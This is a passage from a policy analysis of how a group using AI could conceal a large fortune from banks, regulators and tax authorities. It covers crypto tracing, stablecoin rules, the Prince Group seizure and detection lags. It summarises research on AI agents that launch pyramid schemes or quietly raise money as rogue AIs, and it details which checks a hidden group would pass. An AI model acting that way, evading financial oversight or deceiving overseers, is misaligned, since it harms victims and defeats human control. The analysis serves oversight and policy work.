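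American exchanges must also report customers' sales to the IRS, starting with sales made in 2025. Congress cancelled a plan to extend this rule to decentralised platforms, where no firm holds customers' coins. EU platforms began collecting similar information in January 2026, including the total each customer sends to private wallets, and tax authorities will first exchange it in 2027. If the partners bought their bitcoin through an EU platform, a tax inspector could learn how much they moved to private wallets, but not what happened to it afterwards.

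The last obstacle to spending cryptocurrency is often the seller. A power company or landowner usually wants dollars, so either the partners sell their coins before paying or the seller does so afterwards. In both cases, an exchange or bank may ask where the money came from. In 2021 Congress extended the requirement that businesses report large cash payments to include cryptocurrency, but in January 2024 the IRS told businesses to wait to report cryptocurrency payments until it had written the rules.

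### Stablecoins under the GENIUS Act

Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can freeze their tokens at any address, even in a private wallet. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Seizes About $15 Billion in Bitcoin* (2025) describes the Secret Service's $225 million seizure, a few months before the Prince Group case, as a record. That money was in Tether's token, and because Tether could freeze it, it was much easier to seize than bitcoin would have been.

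The GENIUS Act of July 2025 creates federal licensing for stablecoin issuers. It takes effect on 18 January 2027, together with a rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the OCC rule covers reserves, redemption and custody, but leaves anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties to a separate rulemaking.

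FinCEN and OFAC proposed most of those duties on 8 April 2026, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT, Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* explains that issuers would count as financial institutions under the BSA and would need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject transactions. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) adds that the duties would cover later trading in the tokens as well as their first sale.

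The April proposal did not cover customer identification, according to Sidley's *FinCEN, Office of Foreign Assets Control Propose Anti-Money-Laundering Program and Sanctions Requirements*. A proposal on customer identification existed by August, but Wolters Kluwer (2026) still described all these rules as proposed. The April rules would start 12 months after the final version is published, according to Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act*. Even if that happened this month, they would not apply until December 2027, almost a year after the act does.

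The rules would help most against a group that had committed a crime or was under sanctions, because an issuer needs a reason to freeze tokens and a large lawful balance isn't one. The issuer also may not know who owns the tokens, since people can receive them from another wallet without opening an account with the issuer.

### The Prince Group's 127,271 bitcoins

The largest known case of hidden cryptocurrency involves Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. US prosecutors allege that he ran compounds where trafficked workers were forced to defraud people online. In October 2025 they sought forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoins, then worth about $15 billion, that had once been in his private wallets. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* calls this the largest forfeiture action in the department's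 history. Chen denies the charges.

According to the complaint, by about 2020 the coins were held at 25 addresses, and Chen kept the keys himself. The coins came mainly from accounts at exchanges and from bitcoin mining, in which computers earn new coins by verifying transactions. In one series of payments, a single address received about 11,116 newly mined coins directly over eight months. An AI group could also be paid straight into a private wallet, without a bank or exchange. But a mining business still has ordinary costs. Between November 2022 and March 2023, Prince Group's mining company in Laos received over $60 million from a shell company, which also bought a Rolex and paid an executive's wife.

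The group's shell companies also used an American bank. In January 2019 one of them, FTI, told the bank its income was "personal wealth" and that it expected to deposit about $2 million a month. It deposited about $28 million in February. A second company gave the same explanation and estimate, and deposited $22.5 million in one month the following year. A bank's monitoring should detect such mismatches. The bank later closed and settled with regulators over its transaction monitoring, particularly of cryptocurrency customers.

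FBI analysts traced the coins through a long series of splits and recombinations. In one case, money from a mining pool went to 22 addresses, came back together at one and then moved on to Chen's wallets. Two features of the ledger were especially useful:

- Three addresses had spent coins jointly with a fourth, which carried the label "Lubian.com", the name of a mining business. Joint spending normally means that one owner has all the keys.
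- Only 30% of the coins reaching Lubian's addresses were newly mined. At most mining operations the share is above 80%, so the FBI suspected that Lubian was mixing in other money.

The case is weaker evidence for tracing than it first appears, because investigators also had Chen's records, including lists of his addresses and diagrams of the routes the money took. Nobody outside the government knows whether investigators could have identified him from the ledger alone.

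| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–July 2018 | About 41,800 bitcoins leave a Chinese exchange; 24,000 of them reach Chen's wallets the next year |
| December 2020 | Someone takes the whole hoard, then worth about $3.5 billion |
| June 2024 | The coins move for the first time since then |
| October 2025 | The US reveals that it has them, charges Chen and sanctions his network |
| January 2026 | Cambodia sends Chen to China |
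| March 2026 | Chen asks the court to dismiss the forfeiture case; the coins are worth about $9 billion |
| June 2026 | The US asks the judge to make Chen and Prince Group answer written questions |

Chen therefore lost the money almost five years before the public learned of it. According to Bloomberg's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026), the theft went unreported for years, and the government won't explain how it got the coins. Theories include a flaw in how Lubian generated its keys, an insider and a government hack. A Chinese state agency accuses the United States of stealing the coins. As ICIJ's *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure* points out, the coins were visible on the ledger throughout, in wallets whose owner nobody could name.

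The first large transfers took place seven and a half years before the announcement. Detecting the coins took at most that long, since American officials may have known about them much earlier. It is also unclear what first led officials to Chen, though it could plausibly have been his alleged victims. According to US Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*, the FBI broke up a laundering network in New York in 2022 and identified 259 Americans who had lost $18 million to scammers at one of the group's compounds. A group that earned its bitcoin by trading would leave no such victims.

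The forfeiture case also depends on linking the coins to a crime. Chen's lawyers argue that prosecutors haven't done this, and that some of the frauds in the complaint took place in 2021 and 2022, after the coins had stopped moving. ICIJ found that a photograph in the indictment, presented as showing the group's violence, came from a Mongolian website's story about a man stuck in a garden chair. The judge has to decide how much these problems matter. MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026) reports that the government asked for this order in June.

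The first round of sanctions on Prince Group, in October 2025, hit 146 targets, including 117 businesses that were mostly offshore shell companies. The US Treasury added nine people and 26 entities in 2026, according to its *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*. One of the nine was Hu Xiaowei, allegedly the group's second-in-command. OCCRP's *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia’s Prince Group* reports that the first round had listed him under only one of his four identities.

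### What changes when an AI has the wallet

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that AI agents with cryptocurrency could cause kinds of harm that agents with bank accounts could not. In their main example, someone tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They base their argument on four properties of the technology.

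**Sovereignty.** No bank or government controls the network, so nobody can halt a payment or freeze an ordinary account. Marino and Juels conclude that a harmful agent could be very hard to stop, even after someone had noticed it. The Prince Group case supports this conclusion for bitcoin, because the US government got the coins only after someone had obtained the keys. Stablecoins are an exception, because their issuers can freeze them. Marino and Juels acknowledge this but observe that launderers still like these tokens, which suggests that the power to freeze has limits.

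The mixing service Tornado Cash pools many people's coins so that the ledger no longer shows which deposit funded which withdrawal. OFAC sanctioned it in August 2022, but its smart contracts kept running because nobody could switch them off. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that this unchangeable code was not property that OFAC could block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Americans can now lawfully use the service, though not to launder criminal proceeds or break other laws.

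Prosecutors can still charge the people behind a mixer. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but it couldn't agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. An exchange may also refuse coins that come from a mixer. A mixer hides a $2 billion fortune much less well than a small sum, because a deposit far larger than everyone else's stands out.

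**Immutability.** Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment or, in most cases, change a smart contract. Marino and Juels worry that a fraudulent contract could keep attracting victims after its creator had gone. Immutability matters less for hidden wealth, and it can even hurt the owner. One agent meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and Chen can't reverse the transfer of his bitcoin. The permanent records also preserve evidence for investigators.

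**Pseudonymity.** Addresses have no names, so an agent's trading could look like anyone else's. Marino and Juels describe a rogue AI that raises money through routine trades and goes unnoticed until it is too late. They accept the main objection, that the ledger's openness and the checks at exchanges often reveal who someone is. FBI analysts could follow Chen's coins through dozens of addresses, but they had a suspect and his notes. Tracing tools are much less useful to someone who has no suspect and is looking for an unusually successful trader, who may have broken no law.

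A smart contract can pay automatically when its conditions are met, so buyer and seller needn't trust each other. Marino and Juels fear that AI agents could use such contracts to recruit criminals, or to buy computing power from honest suppliers who don't know that their customer is an AI. The second use is more relevant to a lawful AI group. But it works only when the contract can verify what was delivered, and software can confirm that a rented server ran a calculation far more easily than it can confirm that a builder finished a data centre.

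Marino and Juels recommend testing agents for these abilities before release, limiting their spending, and requiring human approval of unusual payments. These measures could restrain an agent that acts against its owner's wishes, but they would do little to stop a group that wants the agent to hide its money, because the group's members would set the limits and approve the payments.

### Who the customer is when an agent pays

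*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that buy and sell, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that keeps money or payment credentials over time, plans and makes payments independently, needs no human approval for each payment, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. Its definition of a wallet includes bank-like accounts and borrowed payment details, so an agent can count as fully autonomous and still spend from an account in a human's name.

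The legal answer depends on that difference. Firms identify the account holder, and neither a wallet nor an AI agent is a legal person who could be a customer.

| How the agent pays | Whom a firm would have on file |
|---|---|
| With its user's card or bank account | The user |
| From a wallet at an exchange | The person or company that opened it |
| From a private wallet, to an exchange's customer | The recipient, and perhaps whatever the recipient knows about the sender |
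| From a private wallet, directly to a website | Possibly nobody |

The arrangement in the last row already exists. Under x402, a payment standard that the exchange Coinbase started, a website responds to an agent's request with a price and payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats the request, without needing a billing account. Mao and colleagues describe agents buying data and computing power this way. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would add identity checks and spending limits for agents, but an agent could be verified without its owner being publicly named.

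As with a company run by AI, an investigator should therefore ask who can replace the agent's instructions or move its coins. US law may also treat an agent's operator as a money transmitter, with anti-money-laundering duties, if the operator moves other people's money. A group that moves only its own money would generally not have those duties.

These payments are still small. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of just over $3 million for payments between agents on one platform that had no escrow or verification. Terminal of Truths, perhaps the best-known agent with a wallet, promoted a joke token, and its own holding of the token rose to more than $1 million. SCONE-bench showed that an agent could also steal from flawed smart contracts. For now, though, agents' wallets add little to the amount a group could hide. They mainly reduce the number of humans who know about the payments.

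### How much a group could spend without leaving cryptocurrency

Storing a fortune in cryptocurrency is fairly easy. Chen's hoard was about 0.6% of the roughly 20 million bitcoins in existence, and it sat untouched for three and a half years. The main risks were theft and a fall in price, which cut the hoard's value by 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Stablecoins avoid the price risk, and more than $300 billion of them are in circulation, but their issuers can freeze them.

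Selling billions of dollars' worth is also possible. In the summer of 2024, the German state of Saxony sold nearly 50,000 seized bitcoins for about €2.6 billion in less than four weeks. In July 2025, the financial firm Galaxy Digital sold more than 80,000 bitcoins on behalf of one client for over $9 billion. Both sales went through intermediaries who knew the seller's identity. A group that needs to sell this much will have difficulty finding a firm that can handle the sale and doesn't ask for a name.

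Spending the coins directly is harder. Chen's case offers little evidence about direct spending because the 127,271 bitcoins were savings. The group bought luxuries through shell companies and, for a Picasso, a New York auction house. The blockchain research firm Chainalysis estimates that illicit cryptocurrency flows reached a record $154 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg. But sanctioned entities drove much of the increase, and the total can include the same money more than once if it changes hands several times.

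Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, gives a better idea of how much money one service can launder. The US Treasury found that it laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, or about $95 million a month. It attracted enough attention that FinCEN cut it off from the US financial system.

A careful group could probably spend tens of millions of dollars a year in cryptocurrency on rented computing, software, data and freelancers. With a few cooperative suppliers it might spend in the low hundreds of millions, though each supplier would be another possible witness. These are rough guesses, because nobody publishes how much computing power sellers provide for cryptocurrency. Such a budget could pay for a serious hacking or lobbying campaign, but not for a billion-dollar training run in one year or a data centre costing hundreds of billions. Nearly all the builders,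 chip suppliers and power companies needed for such a data centre would also want to be paid through a bank.

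## Estimate the chance and the delay of discovery

A group that pays most of its suppliers through banks will face bank, registry and sanctions checks. How much these checks hinder the group depends on the chance that at least one of them exposes its fortune, and on how long that takes. I know of no measurement of either for lawful hidden wealth. The nearest evidence is estimates of how much criminal money governments seize, and the histories of a few enormous schemes that were discovered.

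### How much criminal money governments seize

The best-known estimate comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. According to UNODC's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), governments seize much less than 1% of the money that criminals launder, and probably about 0.2%. The researchers pooled earlier studies and concluded that criminals had $1.6 trillion available for laundering in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's output. They compared this with US State Department figures on seizures in money-laundering cases:

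$3.1 billion ÷ $1,600 billion ≈ 0.2%

The seizures took place in only 38 countries, with more than 80% of the money in North America, while the $1.6 trillion covers the whole world, so the true rate is probably higher. But even if governments had seized five times as much, the rate would be only about 1%. For comparison, UNODC reports that authorities seize more than 20% of the world's illegal opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine.

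Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) instead surveyed the national offices that trace criminal assets, asking how much their countries had frozen and confiscated between 2010 and 2014. Twenty-one offices gave figures for frozen assets and 15 for confiscated ones. Europol averaged the answers, expressed them as a share of national output and applied that share to the whole EU. This gave estimates of €2.4 billion frozen and €1.2 billion confiscated each year. Another research project had estimated that illegal markets in the EU earned about €110 billion a year, so the amounts frozen and confiscated were equal to 2.2% and 1.1% of those earnings.

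These figures are less precise than their decimal points suggest. Europol left the highest and lowest answers out of its averages, including one office's report of almost €4 billion in confiscations for 2013, more than three times Europol's estimate for the entire EU. That figure may be so high because some offices reported running totals instead of a single year's amount. If it does cover only one year, adding it would raise the rate to just under 5%.

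The confiscation rate also depends on the denominator. Europol's €110 billion is only 0.9% of the EU's output. If European criminals laundered 2.7% of output, as UNODC estimates for the world, the rate would fall from Europol's 1.1% to about 0.3%.

Newer figures look similar. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* (2026) cites a paper from the Cypriot presidency of the EU Council, which puts the confiscation rate below 2% and organised crime's annual income at €139 billion or more. Compliance Week's *FATF focus on criminal asset recovery points to a more investigatory role* attributes to the FATF an estimate that authorities intercept 1% to 2% of a $4 trillion black economy. But FATF (2025) attributes the low percentages to Interpol and UNODC, so some of these numbers may come from the same few estimates. The FATF itself rates more than 80% of jurisdictions as having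 low or moderate effectiveness at recovering assets.

### Pol's argument that the rules barely work

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) draws the harshest conclusion from such figures, arguing that AML policy has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances and costs over a hundred times what it recovers. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the numbers behind this. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

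Pol blames the design of the system more than the banks that run it. He points out that the modern system, which he dates from 1990, has never had a measurable target for reducing crime, and that the official effectiveness ratings mostly count activities. He therefore doubts that repeating the usual fixes will help. The blog post goes further and calls for scrapping the main laws.

In an earlier study, Pol divided the money that countries confiscated by their own estimates of criminal proceeds and found rates from 0.1% to 3.3%. He explains the study in an ACC Docket interview, *"Almost Completely Ineffective" Money Laundering Regulations*. Whether a country's AML rules covered professionals made no material difference to the rate, which is a reason to doubt that extending American rules to lawyers would achieve a great deal. But with rates this low and data this poor, the study could easily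 have missed a real difference.

Pol admits that the data are badly validated and that his findings can't be definitive. His conclusion also goes beyond what his calculation shows. Dividing $3 billion by $3 trillion gives the share of criminal money that authorities recover, but not the rules' effect on crime, which depends on how much crime there would be without them.

### Deterrence and the value of records

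Judge and Kashyap (2024) point out in *Anti-Money Laundering* that if the rules deterred every launderer, there would be nothing to seize. Suppose criminals would launder $200 billion a year without any rules, and the rules deter half of it. If the police then seize $1 billion of the remaining $100 billion, the seizure rate is only 1%, even though laundering has fallen by 50%.

Nobody knows whether the real effect is anywhere near that large. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, tried to add up the costs and benefits for a hypothetical European country of 10 million people. The costs he could estimate came to about €44 million a year, half of it spent by banks and other private firms. The only benefit he could estimate was €474,000 in confiscated money. He marked the rest as unknown, including any fall in laundering or other crime. The resulting 93-to-1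 ratio of costs to benefits means little, because several of his entries rest on a single country's data.

Judge and Kashyap also argue that investigators value the records even when no money is seized. In one of their examples, FinCEN analysed about 7,000 bank reports in 2022 and found 454 that described transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, senior officials and people under sanctions. Most of the 454 mentioned earlier FinCEN guidance. Banks can evidently find a particular kind of customer once the government has described it, and they would probably need similar guidance before they looked for concealed AI fortunes.

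Judge and Kashyap doubt that a seizure rate can measure how well the rules work, but they still regard the low seizure estimates as a sign that the present system has much room for improvement.

### Why these rates may not apply to lawful wealth

An investigator can learn very little about the chance of exposure from a seizure rate. Europol's 1.1% is the share of criminal income that courts confiscated, although Judge and Kashyap describe it as the share of illegal activity that was detected. Police may know about a great deal of money that they can't find or can't prove to be criminal. The confiscation rate for a lawful AI fortune should be zero, no matter how many officials know about it.

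A fortune of billions should be easier to notice than the average criminal's income, because its owners can't spend most of it on living expenses. Nearly all of it has to sit in accounts, companies or other assets that leave records. UNODC described a similar difference in its study of cocaine, which estimated that 92% of wholesale profits were available for laundering but only 46% of retail profits, because small dealers spend much of their income on living expenses. However, a lawful explanation makes a fortune easier to defend once somebody asks about it.

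Americans with secret foreign accounts are a closer comparison than drug dealers, since many of them presumably earned the money lawfully. In 2009 the IRS offered reduced penalties to people who came forward. More than 100,000 taxpayers used this and related programmes, and paid over $11 billion in tax, interest and penalties. Judge and Kashyap see this as evidence of how much the rules had missed. The response also suggests that fear of discovery can make people disclose hidden money. But the average payment was only about $110,000, and someone hiding $1 billion would have better advisers than most of these taxpayers had.

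Investigators can identify an owner without finding the money. According to the European Public Prosecutor's Office's *Seizures and confiscation of criminal assets*, courts and other authorities granted it freezing orders worth €1.13 billion in 2025. The office froze €288.93 million, about a quarter, even though these cases had known suspects.

### Three schemes that came to light

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, acquired its Estonian branch in 2007. By 2015 about €200 billion had passed through the accounts of the branch's foreign customers, many of them shell companies. The bank later commissioned an inquiry, which found that most of the customers it examined were suspicious.

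Warnings began almost immediately. In 2007 Estonia's financial supervisor criticised the branch, and Russia's central bank told the Danish supervisor about suspicious payments through it. In 2013 JPMorgan stopped handling the branch's dollar payments. That December Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske's trading business in the Baltics, reported to head office that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. He had noticed that a British customer's public filings showed no activity while large sums moved through its bank account. Danske wound the business down over the next two years, but the public learned of the suspicious payments only in 2017, mainly through the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*.

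US prosecutors say a group around the financier Jho Low took about $4.5 billion from the Malaysian state fund 1MDB. In September 2009, $700 million meant for a joint venture went to a company called Good Star. When bankers asked who owned Good Star, 1MDB officials said their partner in the venture did, but the owner was Low. The thefts continued for years, until a former employee of the partner firm gave its files to the journalist Clare Rewcastle Brown, who published her first story based on them in February 2015.

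FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that opened in 2019, told customers to send their dollars to bank accounts belonging to Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. One account was in the name of an Alameda affiliate, North Dimension, whose application listed the account's purpose as trading. Alameda spent billions of dollars of customers' money. Prosecutors said some of it paid for a stake of about $500 million in the AI developer Anthropic. The public knew about the investment but not where the money came from. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX turned out to be about $8 billion short.

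| Scheme | Size | From start to public exposure | Checks it triggered | What broke the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danske's Estonian branch | About €200 billion in payments, much of it suspicious | 10 years | Warnings from supervisors; JPMorgan's withdrawal | An insider's report ended the business; journalists exposed it |
| 1MDB | About $4.5 billion stolen | 5½ years | Bankers' questions about who owned Good Star | A former employee's files, published by a journalist |
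| FTX | About $8 billion missing | 3½ years | A bank's questions about the purpose of an account | A leaked balance sheet, followed by collapse |

The checks raised suspicion in all three cases. At 1MDB and FTX, a false answer satisfied the bank. At Danske, the authorities had their first warnings within a year, so the delay before detection was arguably very short, yet the payments continued for about eight more years. Banks may also have helped by filing confidential suspicious activity reports.

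A lawful AI group probably would not be exposed the way FTX and 1MDB were. FTX collapsed because the money was gone, and 1MDB had debts that it struggled to pay. A group with a profitable trading model would have no such shortfall and no victims, so the main risk of exposure would come from insiders and journalists.

The table also includes only schemes that somebody discovered. Better-hidden ones are missing, so the typical lag could be longer than these cases suggest. OFAC took four years to block Kerimov's American trust, even though his name was already on the sanctions list.

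### Combining several checks

An investigator who wants the overall chance of exposure has to combine the separate checks. Suppose that within one year a bank has a 10% chance of exposing the group, an insider or journalist has a 20% chance, and a registry search has a 5% chance. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the three checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

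1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.316, or 31.6%

The checks are unlikely to be independent, though. A broker's statement that satisfies the bank may also satisfy a journalist, and a nominee with a genuine passport can get past both the bank and the registry. In the worst case, the weaker checks catch only groups that an insider or journalist would have exposed anyway. The total chance of discovery is then 20%, the same as for the best single check.

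How much the checks overlap affects which improvements are worth making. If they are independent, doubling the bank's chance to 20% raises the total chance of discovery to 39.2%, doubling the registry's to 10% raises it to 35.2%, and doubling the chance of exposure by an insider or journalist to 40% raises it to 48.7%. If the checks overlap completely, only the increase in insider or journalist exposure raises the total in this example.

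The chance of exposure may also rise much more slowly over time than a constant annual rate implies. If the group faced an independent 31.6% chance every year, the total would be about 25% over the nine months in Forethought's calculation of how a company might outgrow its rivals, 53% after two years and 85% after five. But a group that escapes exposure for a year has probably hidden its wealth well, and it will probably continue to do so because it has the same advisers, companies and cover story.

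### What a delay is worth to the group

The damage from a given detection lag depends on how fast the money grows in the meantime. If a fortune starts at *W* and doubles every *d* months, after *t* months it is worth:

*W* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

A group that starts with $10 million and doubles it every three months has $2.56 billion after two years, or eight doublings. If it doubles the money only once a year, it has $40 million after two years. The table repeats the calculation for the delays at FTX and 1MDB. The growth rates are again illustrative.

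| Detection lag | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $160 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| 2 years | $2.56 billion | $160 million | $40 million |
| 3½ years, as at FTX | $164 billion | $1.28 billion | $113 million |
| 5½ years, as at 1MDB | $42 trillion | $20.5 billion | $453 million |

With yearly doubling, even the 1MDB delay leaves the group with less than half a billion dollars, much less than a frontier training run costs. With doubling every three months, an investigation that takes one year instead of two leaves the group with $2.4 billion less. At that rate, a bank that reviewed the company annually would find it sixteen times as large as at the last review.

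The $42 trillion figure is absurd, since it would be about a tenth of the world's physical capital. Something would slow the growth long before wealth reached that level, and an estimate of the threat depends heavily on when that slowdown starts.

### What slows the growth

A trader's own orders move the price. A common rule of thumb is that this effect grows with the square root of the order's size as a fraction of the day's trading volume. If a share's price typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume would push the price by roughly 0.2%, and an order for 25% would push it by about 1%. If the AI's forecast would earn 0.5% before this effect, the trade stops being profitable at about 6% of the day's volume. Better forecasts and trading in more markets both raise that limit, but the fortune still becomes harder to double as it grows.

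Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, perhaps the most successful trading fund in history, returned an average of about 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm. At that rate, $10 million doubles in about 16 months and reaches only $28 million after two years. Renaissance has also kept the fund to roughly $10 billion and paid out profits, because its strategies can't absorb much more. A stronger AI might well beat this record, particularly while its fortune is small, but it would need to return 1,500% a year to double its money every three months.

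A group that sells products or services needs customers, and billions of dollars in sales are hard to hide. Large orders for chips or electricity also attract attention, and a large enough stake in a listed company must be disclosed. The chance of exposure therefore probably rises as the fortune grows, rather than staying fixed as in the calculation above.

Concealment also lowers returns. UNODC observes that people investing criminal money choose what is least likely to attract attention over what pays best. A lawful group that wanted to stay hidden would face a milder version of the same choice. It might split its trades among many brokers, avoid the most profitable but conspicuous deals, or leave money idle while a new company opened its accounts. If these precautions lengthened the doubling time from three months to four, the two-year total would fall by three quarters, from $2.56 billion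 to $640 million, even if the rules never exposed the group.

Suppose instead that the money doubles every three months until it reaches $1 billion, and once a year after that. The group reaches $1 billion in about 20 months. It has $1.3 billion after two years and about $14 billion after 5½ years, instead of $42 trillion. That would still buy a great deal of computing power, but fortunes of that size already exist, and the later years leave time for an ordinary investigation.

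The result depends most on the doubling time and the size at which growth slows. Lengthening the doubling time from three months to a year cuts the two-year result by a factor of 64, whereas starting with $100 million instead of $10 million multiplies it by only ten. The seizure statistics and the old scandals contain no evidence of how fast a private AI model can make money. An investigator could learn more from the group's brokerage statements, which would show how quickly the account had grown and whether its growth was already slowing.

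## Decide who would act, and what stronger rules would cost

Suppose an investigator has the five partners' brokerage statements, showing $2 billion that doubles every six months, and a bank has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) that names all five and lists their 40 companies. Someone in government still has to open a case, and most of the offices that might open one have lost staff since 2024.

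### Fewer people to read the reports

FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* reports that the agency received nearly 29 million filings in fiscal year 2025 and had the equivalent of 259 full-time employees, or one for every 112,000 filings. FinCEN is asking for 42 more posts in 2027, including 20 to streamline the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements and four to work on AI tools for analysing financial intelligence.

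In the table, the FinCEN headcounts come from AML Intelligence (2026), the figures for the office that includes OFAC come from the Treasury Department, and those for IRS examiners come from the Journal of Accountancy. The Associated Press reported the cut in criminal investigators. Reuters journalists Heath and Lynch counted the prosecutors from court dockets.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
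| FinCEN headcount | 275 (November 2024) | 244 (November 2025) |
| FinCEN appropriation | $190.2 million (fiscal 2025) | $185.2 million (fiscal 2026) |
| Staff of the Treasury office that includes OFAC | 708 (fiscal 2025) | 709 (fiscal 2026) |
| That office's appropriation | $227.8 million (fiscal 2025) | $237.7 million (fiscal 2026) |
| IRS examination and collection staff | 27,217 (September 2024) | 17,517 (January 2026) |
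| IRS criminal investigators and their support staff | 3,474 (fiscal 2024) | About 10% fewer (fiscal 2025) |
| Justice Department lawyers appearing in tax prosecutions, January to early November | About 420 (2024) | About 160 (2025) |

IRS criminal investigators are hard to replace because no other federal agency may investigate income tax crimes. According to IRS Criminal Investigation's *IRS-CI Annual Report 2025* (2025), some agents began helping with immigration arrests in May 2025, and others later joined policing operations in Washington and Memphis. New investigations of abusive tax schemes, such as sham shelters sold to wealthy clients, fell from 92 to 34. *Wyden, Merkley, Colleagues Probe Collapse in IRS Investigations of Wealthy Tax Cheats*, from Senator Wyden's office, describes a letter in which Democratic senators complained of a collapse in such cases.

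However, the same annual report shows that new money-laundering investigations rose from 1,080 to 1,153, and that the amount of tax fraud agents identified more than doubled. The unit is still productive, but it opened far fewer of the cases that most resemble hiding a fortune.

Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27% in fiscal 2025. An inspector general's *Snapshot Report* found that about a third of the IRS's revenue agents, who conduct the more complex audits, had left or agreed to leave by January 2026. Revenue from tax enforcement fell 5% in fiscal 2025, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The Treasury replied that enforcement revenue had risen 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026. Much of this revenue comes from old unpaid bills, so neither figure is strong evidence of whether the IRS would start a difficult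 new audit.

Prosecutors have also moved to other work. Wiggins (2026) reports in *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers* that white-collar prosecutions are at their lowest in at least four decades, while more than half of new federal prosecutions concern immigration. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency, told Law360 that the impression was "almost one of impunity". The Justice Department answered that helping with immigration enforcement had not weakened its white-collar work.

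Software could make up for some of the lost staff. FinCEN planned to give outside users a tool for searching the text of suspicious activity reports (SARs) by meaning, with release due by September 2026. If the tool works, investigators could search for tiny companies with enormous trading profits without first having a suspect.

### No office for lawful power

Even a fully staffed government might do nothing about the partners, because each office needs a particular reason to act.

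| Office | What it needs | What it could do about a lawful fortune |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | A link to illicit finance | Pass the report on |
| Federal prosecutors | Evidence of a crime | Make preliminary inquiries, then close the file |
| IRS examiners | A possible tax bill | Audit the partners, but keep the results confidential |
| Bank supervisors | A failure by the bank | Check that the bank knows its customer |
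| OFAC | A foreign threat that fits an existing programme | Nothing, if the group is all American |
| Antitrust authorities | A merger or an abuse of market power | Review large acquisitions |

Nobody on this list has the job of adding up a private fortune and assessing what its owners could do with it. A congressional committee can investigate anything on which Congress might legislate, but it would first have to hear about the group, and the bank's staff are not allowed to show it the SAR.

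Bank supervisors could once consider reputation risk, the damage a bank might suffer from being associated with a customer. A supervisor could have used it to question why a bank was serving a secretive group with political ambitions. OCC (2026) lists a final rule of April 2026 that prohibits regulators from using it. The concept was vague enough to be easily abused, as the disputes over closed accounts show, but nothing more precise has replaced it for this purpose.

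An employee who wanted to expose the group would also have trouble finding the right office. An opinion article in American Banker argues that FinCEN's whistleblower programme lacks enforcement staff and final rules. The programme pays awards out of penalties, so even if the programme worked perfectly, an employee who reported a lawful fortune would earn nothing.

A good reason for the gap is that an office able to investigate people for being rich and ambitious would itself be a dangerous concentration of power, particularly if the President could fire its head at will.

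### Friends in government

Forethought warns that a powerful leader could remove safeguards on the way to seizing power. A group with allies in the White House or the Treasury could weaken the financial checks in several ways.

The simplest way for an official to help an AI group is to change a rule for everyone. The Treasury exempted nearly every company from the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) without a vote in Congress. There is no sign that it did so to help an AI group, but an official who wanted to could use the same power without naming the beneficiary.

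Officials can also leave a rule in place but not enforce it. Under FinCEN's April proposal, bank regulators would have to notify and consult FinCEN before taking significant action against a bank, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. This could make enforcement more consistent. It would also give the Treasury's political leadership early warning, and a chance to object, whenever a supervisor found fault with a friendly group's bank.

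The group could use the records against its rivals. SARs and bank files show who funds a competing AI developer, which suppliers it depends on and where it keeps its cash. Because SARs are secret, the rival might never learn that anyone had looked. There is already suspicion of similar monitoring. In December 2025 the bank regulator OCC (2025) said it was looking for banks that had helped federal law enforcement monitor people whose payments suggested certain political views. Sanctions are a cruder tool because they need a foreign link, but a rival with foreign investors or partners would be exposed to them.

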